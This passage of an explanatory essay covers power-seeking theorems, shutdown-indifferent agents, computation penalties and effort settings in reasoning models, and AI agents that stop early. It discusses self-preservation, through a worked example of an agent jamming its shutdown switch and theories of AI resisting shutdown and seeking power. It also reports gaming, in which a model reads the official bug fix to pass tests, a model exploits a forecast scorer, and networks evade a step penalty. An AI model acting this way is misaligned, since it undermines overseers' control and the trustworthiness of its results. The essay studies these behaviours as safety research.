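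The result covers satisficers that choose at random among all options above a threshold, as well as quantilizers and several other procedures. In the Pac-Man game, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts the endings worth 10 and 5. It always survives if death is worth 0, and otherwise survives half the time. The table gives each procedure's chance of survival, averaged over the six assignments of values. The last row adds Simon's original rule, with the player considering death first.

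| How the player chooses | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Takes the best ending | 2/3 |
| Takes the worst ending | 2/3 |
| Ignores the values and picks at random | 2/3 |
| Picks at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2/3 |
| Takes the first ending worth at least 3, starting with death | 1/3 |

A player that picks at random survives as often as one that pursues its goal perfectly, because the player survives in two of the three endings. The tendency the theorem describes comes from the number of options, and an agent can show it without wanting power.

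Simon's rule is an exception because the order of search breaks the symmetry. The player accepts death whenever it is good enough, even if a thousand more fruits are added. An agent that considers the easiest option first, and finds being switched off both easy and acceptable, would therefore not tend to resist it.

Whether an agent is retargetable also depends on its ability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and treasure. A learning algorithm called DQN explored so poorly that no reward for collecting items could have taught it to leave the first room, so it wasn't retargetable in the relevant sense. Suppose a better algorithm can also reach a sword three rooms away, but stays in the first room because the key there gives more reward. Swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would make it leave. Turner and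 Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget, since developers want systems they can use for many tasks.

### Putting a price on options

A cost attached to an action also breaks the symmetry, because it stays with the action when we rearrange the values of outcomes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that we can calculate exact probabilities if we assume that the utilities of outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed. He leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power at a high cost or with a limited chance of success. A small example gives a sense of how much these factors could matter.

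Suppose one action leads to a single outcome. Another costs k and lets the agent choose among three other outcomes. The values of the four outcomes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The second action is better if the value of its best outcome exceeds that of the single outcome by more than k.

If the single outcome is worth x, the chance that all three alternatives are worth less than x + k is (x + k)³. The chance that at least one is worth more is 1 − (x + k)³. Averaging this over all values of x, and counting zero when x is above 1 − k because nothing could then repay the cost, gives the share of goals that favour the second action:

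(1 − k) − (1 − k⁴)/4

The same calculation works for other numbers of options.

| Cost k | Choice among 3 | Choice among 10 | Unlimited choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 81% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 41% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 16% | 25% |

Adding more options pushes the share towards 100% if they are free. If they cost k, measured as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes, the share can't rise above 1 − k, however many options there are. With three options, a cost of one quarter is enough to turn a strong tendency into an even split.

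These figures depend on gains and costs being of similar size. If each of the three outcomes could be worth anything up to 10, while the single outcome still lay between 0 and 1, then 99.9% of goals would justify a cost of 0.5. A cost also matters less when an agent incurs it once and benefits for a long time. If the outcome lasts forever and the discount factor is γ, a one-time cost of k has the same effect as a cost of k(1 − γ) in the formula. At k = 0.5, the share of goals that justify the cost is 27% if the outcome lasts one step. If it lasts forever, the share is 70% when γ is 0.9 and almost 75% when γ is 0.99. Aversion to effort therefore restrains an impatient agent much more than a patient one, and does little when the benefit is many times larger than the cost of the effort.

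We can add risk in the same way. Suppose seeking power has no upfront cost, but succeeds only with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent with an outcome worth 0. The attempt is then the better choice for 3p/4 of goals, or 38% when p is 0.5. If the single outcome is never worth more than 0.1, that share rises to 99.8%, because the agent has little to lose by trying.

The example also assumes that every goal treats the cost as a loss, but some agents might enjoy acquiring things. If a cost of 0.25 were equally likely to be a loss of 0.25 or a pleasure worth 0.25, the share would be 71%, only slightly below the 75% for free options. A cost makes agents in general less likely to seek power only if most of them count it as a loss. Training could produce such a shared aversion, but not knowing an agent's goals gives no reason to expect one.

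### Useful to have or worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that it does not follow from something being useful to an agent that the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. He adds that having more options can also be a burden, since they take longer to think through. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and accumulate resources first.

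Some people reply that the costs of acquiring resources would be much lower for a superintelligent AI. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about the AI's desires, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't allow. His answer is only partly convincing, because the number of hours a job takes doesn't depend on the agent's desires, even though how much it dislikes using each hour does. A more capable AI would need fewer hours, but each might be worth more to it in other uses, so the opportunity cost of acquiring resources could fall or rise as AI improves.

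Gallow then tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires are random. In a single decision between two actions, with no later choices, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds that it tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or allow more choices later. The bias towards certainty can be mild, as in one illustration where three actions have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. Other philosophers dispute the reasoning about preserving desires, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

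The bias towards later choices also produces the 75% for free options. Gallow denies that this bias amounts to a drive for survival or power. For example, suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the decision, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette offers more possible choices, so a random agent tends to favour it, other things being equal. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would give an AI more choices, because other agents create many of the decisions it faces.

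### From some power to catastrophic power

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if many agents would pursue power, they might not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. To predict a catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that agents want power strongly enough to sacrifice everything else that matters to them. Counting reward functions doesn't measure how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, so it can't show how much the agent would sacrifice for power.

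Thorstad also questions what we can infer about behaviour from the counting. An agent that values being shut down acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of them would favour staying on. The rearrangements matter only if its designers could easily have produced one by mistake. Designers don't assign values at random, and it is hard to see how training would swap the value of being switched off with the value of a finished task. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

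In his most striking objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of every other branch, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this correctly predicts how agents will behave, engineers could easily make AI safe by adding a Dreamland. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, we can't predict what agents will do by counting states.

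In the example with costs, splitting the single outcome into three independent outcomes cuts the share at zero cost from 75% to 50%. If the three are near-duplicates with the same value, the share stays at 75%. Defenders of the theorems can dismiss Dreamland by saying that near-duplicates shouldn't count separately, but the same reasoning makes power less appealing. To an agent that only wants one car painted pink, most of the futures that power would open up are also near-duplicates, and it would accept only a very small cost to choose among them.

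### How much of the thesis survives

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, then every agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes strictly prefers it. Such an agent would accept at least some sacrifice or risk to get there, which partly answers Gallow, but the amount could be tiny.

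Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict the more likely choice in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and have an equal chance of each of the other three. In the other position, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

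| What the agent values | Rule one out | Raise one to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | **1** | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | **1/2** |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, and one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. We can't tell which position gives an agent more useful power without knowing something about its standards. This makes it harder to predict what satisficers would do, since they may be content with most outcomes.

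The uncertainty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Almost every agent would be tempted by such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. These theorems can't show whether real AI systems will ever have a chance at absolute power.

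He also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept whatever topping any one of them suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't defer. On the other hand, Tarsney observes that power-seeking doesn't have to be highly probable to justify concern, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying enough.

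Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis is unclear until we explain what it means to promote a goal. If any increase in the chance of success counts, a one-in-a-billion improvement promotes the goal. A maximiser with no costs would pursue that improvement, but an agent with even a slight aversion to work would ignore it.

### Agents that would pay nothing to stay on

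The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes making agents unwilling to give anything up to gain one kind of power, control over when people shut them down. Unlike a lazy agent, which is reluctant to work on anything, his agent could work hard at its task until somebody switched it off.

Thornley's agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers making 20 widgets in ten hours to making 19 in ten hours, but it has no preference between any ten-hour run and any one-hour run. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between making 2 widgets in one hour and 20 in ten would prefer making 21 in ten hours to making 2 in one, while Thornley's agent would still have no preference.

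Suppose such an agent thinks its managers are equally likely to switch it off after one hour or after ten. It could jam the switch using material that would otherwise make one widget, which would make the ten-hour run 99% likely.

| | Widgets in a short run | Widgets in a long run | Chance of a long run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 2 | 20 | 50% | 11 |
| Jams the switch | 1 | 19 | 99% | 18.8 |

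An agent that maximised its average number of widgets would jam the shutdown switch. Thornley's agent only compares runs of the same length. Jamming the switch makes it produce one widget fewer in both short and long runs, so it leaves the switch alone. The theorems about avoiding shutdown don't apply to this agent, because they assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes.

For the proposal to work, an agent with no preference between two outcomes must also be unwilling to give anything up to change their probabilities. Otherwise, it might still jam the switch. Resisting shutdown must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off in runs of every length. If jamming the switch had no downside, the agent would have no reason not to do it, and if the switch contained useful parts, it might take them to make more widgets.

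Developers also have to train these preferences into the agent and make them hold in unfamiliar situations. Thornley's method reduces the reward for a run if the agent has often chosen runs of that length before. The agent then learns to vary the length while doing as well as it can within each run. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds, but they have not tested whether a highly capable AI would keep such preferences.

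The proposal also would not stop an agent from gathering resources for its work. If taking over the factory next door increased the number of widgets in both short and long runs, Thornley's agent would have a reason to do it, although it would not give up anything to stop its managers from switching it off afterwards.

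## How training and effort settings put a price on thinking

The calculations about power treated the cost of effort as a given number. In a trained system, any such number has to come from training, and the obvious candidate is a penalty that developers place on computation. Developers add these penalties to save time and money, and their experiments show how closely a system's behaviour follows the size of the penalty. It is harder to establish whether the system itself represents the penalty.

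### Charging a network for each step

Most neural networks do the same amount of computation on every input, however easy or hard it is. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network vary the number of steps it takes. After each step, an extra unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Without a limit, Graves notes, such a network tends to go on for as long as it can. He therefore added a charge to the quantity that training minimises:

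total loss = prediction error + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost is roughly the number of steps, and τ is the price of each one.

In one test, a network had to say whether a list of up to 64 numbers, each 1 or −1, contained an odd number of 1s. Networks without the extra steps got almost 40% of answers wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. With extra steps and a time penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. In another test, networks predicted text one character at a time and took more steps at the ends of words and sentences, where the next character is harder to guess. The networks' behaviour depended heavily on τ, which Graves had to choose by trial and error. *PonderNet* (2021), which introduced a later method for the same purpose, lists this sensitivity among the weaknesses of Graves's method.

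Graves also describes an unsuccessful version that penalized the expected number of steps, calculated from the stopping unit's outputs. The networks learned to reduce this penalty without reducing computation. They made stopping after the first step look very likely but continued anyway, and they made the values from their final step so large that these still determined the answer.

### What a price per token should do

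Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually train them by rewarding correct answers, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how to add a length penalty to that reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty c for every 100 tokens.

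Suppose a model has no chance of being right at first, and each 100 tokens of thought halve the remaining chance of error. It is right 50% of the time after 100 tokens, 75% after 200 and 87.5% after 300. The next 100 tokens would add only 6.25 percentage points, or 0.0625 of expected reward. If the length penalty c is 0.1 per 100 tokens, the model should stop at 300. If c is 0.01, it should continue to 600 tokens, where it is right 98.4% of the time. As in the rule for the value of computation, the model should keep thinking only while the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

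The same token penalty affects other problems differently. The table gives the best length and the resulting accuracy for problems where each 100 tokens remove a different share of the remaining error.

| Error removed by each 100 tokens | Charge of 0.1 | Charge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 tokens, 100% | 100 tokens, 100% |
| Half | 300 tokens, 87.5% | 600 tokens, 98.4% |
| A quarter | 400 tokens, 68.4% | 1,200 tokens, 96.8% |
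| A twentieth | 0 tokens, 0% | 3,200 tokens, 80.6% |

Cutting the penalty on thinking to a tenth doesn't change how much the model thinks about the easiest problem, but it doubles the thinking on the next and triples it on the third. At the higher penalty, no policy earns more reward on the hardest problem than answering without thinking, though a user would call a model lazy for doing so.

The penalty for thinking matters only relative to the reward for a right answer. If the reward rose from 1 to 10 and the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, the model should think for exactly as long as before.

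### How developers set the price

Developers rarely apply the same length penalty to every task. The survey describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which has the model attempt each training problem several times and penalizes each token more heavily on the problems it usually solves. This saves tokens on easy problems and avoids teaching the model to give up on the hardest ones.

Other methods vary the length penalty within a single chain of thought. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts the chain into pieces, measures how much each piece raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and distributes the penalty according to these contributions. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the penalty by each piece's role in the reasoning.

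A developer can also specify how much a model should think instead of penalizing length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to answer correctly while keeping to a length stated in the prompt. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes applying this method to a larger, Korean model. Its developers added an instruction to think for at most N tokens, with N between 1,024 and 16,384. They rewarded the model for matching N for about 300 training steps, then for staying below N for about 100 more.

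Companies' effort settings combine these techniques, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* describes how several of them work. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow a keyword such as "low" or "high". Alibaba enforces Qwen3's thinking limit by interrupting the model. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget on each problem, counting both its reasoning and the text it sent to its tools. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a continuously variable effort value and a penalty for each token. "Effort" therefore means different things in different products, and these methods don't guarantee that a higher setting will do better on a given task.

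### Overthinking and underthinking

A model overthinks when it keeps thinking after it has stopped helping, and underthinks when it stops too soon or drops a good idea before working it out. Reasoning models partly adjust how much they think to the difficulty of the task. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that DeepSeek-R1 used fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, but still overthought some simple questions. *GIM* (2026), a test that spans several kinds of thinking, found that token use rose roughly exponentially with a question's difficulty for essentially every model.

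Models fail more clearly when tasks are combined. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes an experiment that joined 250 pairs of maths problems into composite questions. A model that weighed the benefit of thinking against the compute it uses should think about as long on a pair as on its two problems separately, unless it is close to a length limit. None of the ten models did so, although most thought longer on harder versions of a single task.

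Models spend some of their excess tokens on second thoughts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" shortened its answers by about 1,000 tokens and left them hardly less accurate. Earlier that year, Yue Wang and colleagues at Tencent had found that models often underthink, abandoning a correct idea before they have developed it. Discouraging words that signal a change of approach made the models' answers more accurate. Frequent changes of direction can therefore waste tokens on easy problems and cause models to miss the answers to hard ones. A penalty on every token discourages useful changes of direction as well as useless ones.

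### What more effort buys

Sun and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of effort settings in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, published in October 2026. They ran eight models at several settings, keeping the tasks and prompts the same. The four benchmarks contained 30 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 jobs in a computer terminal and 44 repairs to real software projects. At every setting, the models attempted each maths problem ten times and each science question four times, but each terminal job and software repair only once.

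Higher effort usually raised the overall score. GPT-5.6-luna, the cheapest of three OpenAI models in the test, solved maths problems in 75.7% of attempts at low effort and 96.7% at extra high. But on tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. More typically, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on software repairs it solved at every setting rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at extra high. It made about twice as many calls to the model, and each call processed the growing record of earlier work.

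The user's time is also scarce. Sun and colleagues valued waiting time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour, which brought the cost of a repair at the extra-high effort setting to $4.62. This assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works. The user's wait, like the company's electricity bill, is not automatically a loss for the model.

Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra high on the terminal jobs, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved before. The extra thinking may not have caused these failures, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next at the same setting. Sun and colleagues checked this with four runs per task on another benchmark and still found such failures, at rates comparable to chance.

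GPT-5.6-sol also looked up the answer more often at higher effort. The software projects came with their past and future edits, including the official fix for each bug. The model read this fix on 7 of the 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and 33 (75.0%) at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the edit history and restricted internet access, its success at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as at low effort under those restrictions. Much of the apparent benefit of effort had therefore come from finding the fix, although a test with 44 tasks and one run each could have missed a modest remaining benefit.

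In one example, copying an answer added to the agent's work. With reasoning switched off, the agent repaired the code in 15 calls for $0.19. At extra high effort, it did the same work, then searched the history, replaced its own repair with the official one and confirmed that the two files matched. That run took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

Switching reasoning off can also be expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. The agent thought less per call but made more calls to compensate. Penalizing only thinking may shift work elsewhere, much as Graves's networks continued to compute while reducing their penalty.

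### A multiplier, a ceiling or a price

Sun and colleagues conclude that an effort setting acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that a model adjusts to the task. At a higher setting, the agents used more computation even on easy tasks, rather than solving them quickly and stopping.

Using some extra tokens on tasks that low effort also solves is still reasonable. In the example where each 100 tokens halve the chance of error, a model that stops at 600 tokens is right 98.4% of the time. In about 89% of those cases, it would already have been right at 300 tokens. The second 300 were useless in hindsight, but the model could not have known this because it could not see which answers were right. A 42-fold increase is much harder to justify this way, because with the error halving every 100 tokens, no plausible reduction in the penalty per token would make a model think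 42 times as long.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested two gpt-oss models on six reasoning tasks. On simple arithmetic, the models used almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort. The absolute differences were larger on tasks that needed longer reasoning. Hu and Wang infer that the effort setting acts as an upper limit, and that the models learned during training how much to think about each problem.

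This result doesn't establish a ceiling, because a lower penalty per token would also lengthen the reasoning on harder problems and leave it unchanged on the easiest ones. But it is evidence against a fixed multiplier in those models. Both studies may be right about the systems they tested, since Sun and colleagues mostly saw their multiplier in newer models, including agents that could keep checking their work. A multiplier is also compatible with the increase in tokens that *GIM* found on harder questions, because it can multiply an amount that already depends on difficulty.

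### Whether agents can forecast their spending

To decide whether to continue, an agent needs some idea of how much work remains and whether it will succeed. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could estimate this. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions by searching for information, repaired software and managed a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run, then showed the model its own progress up to various points and asked it either to give a range for the resources it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

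In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts of how much more budget a run would use were more often too low than too high. Skill at the task did little to improve them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the software tasks, the most of any model, but on successful runs only 30.3% of its forecast ranges contained the amount it went on to use. On runs that were going to fail, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

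An agent with such forecasts would tend to persist for too long even if it weighed effort against reward correctly, whereas the coding agents quit too early. The forecasts still contained useful information. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run when the model first called it impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. So the models had often kept working on tasks that they could recognise as hopeless when asked.

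Training improved some forecasts more than others. On the box puzzles, a small model's accuracy at judging whether it would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it learned from examples. After further reinforcement learning, its predicted cost ranges contained the true value only 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely. The model either called everything impossible or exploited the scoring by giving answers in an invalid format.

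Sun and colleagues asked models to read each task and choose in advance the lowest effort setting that would solve it. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. Starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest if an outside check found a mistake worked better. For GPT-5.6-sol on the terminal jobs, this raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. The method needs a reliable check, and part of its advantage comes from the second attempt.

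### Tokens and human thinking time

People also take longer over hard problems, and Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same problems take reasoning models more tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and models seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles in which they had to infer how one coloured grid turned into another took the most of both. Hu and Wang report that the correlation between people's times and DeepSeek-R1's token counts was 0.57 on average across problems of the same kind, and 0.97 across the seven kinds.

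This does not show that the models need the extra tokens. When Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed how much one gpt-oss model reasoned, its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks (*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*). They suggest that models have seen long solutions to hard problems in training and reproduce that pattern. Hu and Wang reply that the two gpt-oss models' token counts followed finer differences in arithmetic, such as whether a sum required carrying. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to imitate other models' reasoning matched human times much less closely than the models they imitated. Copying long solutions therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole match.

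The match also varies by task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a match in problems that require choosing the best explanation, while *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match in tasks with invented words.

People and models may respond differently to difficulty even when they find the same problems hard. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, partly because some people gave up early. Models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The pattern was similar in an intuitive reasoning task but less clear in a third. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the study compares different models rather than repeated attempts by the same model.

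Wang relates the difference to what further work is likely to achieve and how much each agent values it. A model usually has no other use for its tokens, so it has less reason than a person to stop when progress seems unlikely. But a model that didn't notice it was stuck would also keep working, and the forecasts in *BAGEN* suggest that models often don't notice.

### A price in training and a cost in the model

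A length penalty can change a model's behaviour without giving the model any representation of cost. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, made the general point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In many reinforcement learning algorithms, reward only determines how the network's weights change after an action. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations about rubbish and bins that the robot was using at the time, but it need not produce a robot that thinks about reward or wants it. A length penalty may likewise leave a model with only a habit of brevity, like the mail sorter's fixed procedure.

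Turner's critics reply that a habit will sometimes receive less reward than a policy that predicts what training will reward and aims for that. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that training would therefore tend to favour such policies in a sufficiently capable model. Some systems do pursue predicted reward, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which predicts the rewards of possible moves and searches for the best sequence.

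The reply is especially plausible for effort settings, because the model is given information about the price. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that in Inkling's case, a system message specifies how much effort to spend. A network trained on many problems at many effort levels would find it hard to memorise the best length for every combination. It might do better with an internal variable for the price, which it could compare with the likely benefit of more thought. This wouldn't refute Turner, because a model can use a price to decide how long to think without wanting reward. But it would make effort costly to the model in the mechanistic sense. The model could then have a reason to delegate its work, which a habit of brevity would not give it.

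### How to find a represented cost

Researchers could first test behaviour by stating a new penalty for thinking, such as one that applies only after the first 500 tokens, and seeing whether the model adjusts sensibly without further training. If they doubled both the penalty and the value of a right answer, an agent that weighs one against the other should think for just as long, whereas a model that reacts to words like "expensive" might not. If they reduced only the penalty, the agent should reason longer on hard problems but no longer on the easiest ones. The fixed multiplier that Sun and colleagues describe would fail this last test.

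Passing these tests would show that effort is costly to the model in the behavioural sense. To test the mechanistic sense, researchers would have to look inside the network. They could train a probe, a simple program that estimates the current price of thinking from the network's internal activity. A successful probe would be weak evidence by itself, because a network given the words "low effort" will carry some trace of them whether or not they affect when it stops.

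The researchers would then have to change that activity without changing the prompt. If the activity represents a price, raising it should make the model drop the least valuable parts of a task first, and offering a larger reward for the answer should reverse the effect. The same change should work on unfamiliar tasks and affect tool calls as well as written reasoning, if the price covers both. Shorter answers alone would not be enough evidence, because making the word "wait" less likely also shortens answers without changing any variable for cost. If the model stopped sooner on every task, regardless of the stakes, the researchers would probably have found a stop signal instead of a price.

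## AI agents that stop early: inability, misjudgment or unwillingness

When an agent leaves work undone, its users can rarely inspect the network for an estimate of opportunity cost or a stop signal, so they have to infer the reason from what the agent did. An unfinished job can have several causes. One of the first widely discussed cases involved OpenAI's GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023.

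### GPT-4 in December

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that some users noticed it refusing to complete tasks after Thanksgiving. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's social media account that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". The following February, OpenAI's chief executive announced an improvement, as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*.

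Some users blamed the date. ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the current date, and the model might have learned from its training text that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested this "winter break hypothesis" on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model. He collected 477 answers to one coding request with instructions that gave the month as May, and another 477 with December. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a 5% drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

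CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing this. A small replication could easily fail even if the effect is real. If answer lengths vary as much as Lynch's figures imply, a test with 80 answers for each month would miss a 5% difference almost half the time.

But the hypothesis doesn't explain the complaints well. An answer can be 5% shorter without leaving anything out, and a difference that small doesn't account for refusals. The model would also be imitating people who slow down in December without having their reasons, since the date doesn't change what it takes to produce another token or how much that token is worth.

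Earlier that year, James Zou's team had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 getting worse at some tasks, and he compared the laziness to those unintended changes. The November update could have caused a similar change, with the complaints taking a few weeks to spread. Testing this would require giving the versions from before and after the update the same requests and counting the parts missing from their answers.

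### Less thought about harder puzzles

In 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported behavior in reasoning models that looks like giving up. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023.

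The models at first wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew. Their reasoning became shorter near the puzzle size at which they began to fail almost every time, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper that credits a Claude model as co-author. It points out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles have no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. It also argues that the longest lists of moves exceeded the models' output limits, and that some models said they were cutting the list short for this reason. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves, models could write one for 15 disks.

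The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but output limits explain only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. The models were already failing at ten disks, where the solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, well under the 64,000-token limit. A better explanation may be that writing out a long solution without a mistake is a separate ability. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it has a 36% chance of completing ten disks and practically no chance of completing 15. A model that can write a program to solve the puzzle knows the method, but may still be unable to write out every move correctly.

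Shorter reasoning on the hardest puzzles could therefore be a sensible response to likely failure. A length penalty could also produce it, since a large enough penalty per token makes the hardest problems not worth thinking about. Shojaee and colleagues varied the difficulty of the puzzles but not the penalty for longer reasoning, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How much of its ability an agent uses

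A measure of willingness has to take ability into account. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for the goal it has been given. They estimate what an agent could achieve if it used its abilities fully, then compare this with what it does achieve:

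goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

An agent scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than random actions.

All the tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a single measurement is typically off by about 10%, or 0.8 centimetres for an 8-centimetre block. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce that error to 0.2 centimetres.

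To estimate the score at full ability, Everitt and colleagues ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 centimetres high on average and the best pair is 17.5. If the simulated builder averages 17.4 and the model's real towers average 16.8, the builder beats a random pair by 2.4 centimetres and the model beats it by 1.8. The model's goal-directedness is 1.8 divided by 2.4, or 0.75.

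| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of divisions, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Find such a division and build it, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
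| Combined | Measure, plan and build | All of these |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

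A builder only needs to know which blocks are tallest, not their exact heights, so taking fewer measurements could be reasonable. But most of the models then chose worse arrangements than their measuring skill allowed. The length of the text they had to track didn't explain the drop either.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable trait of a model.

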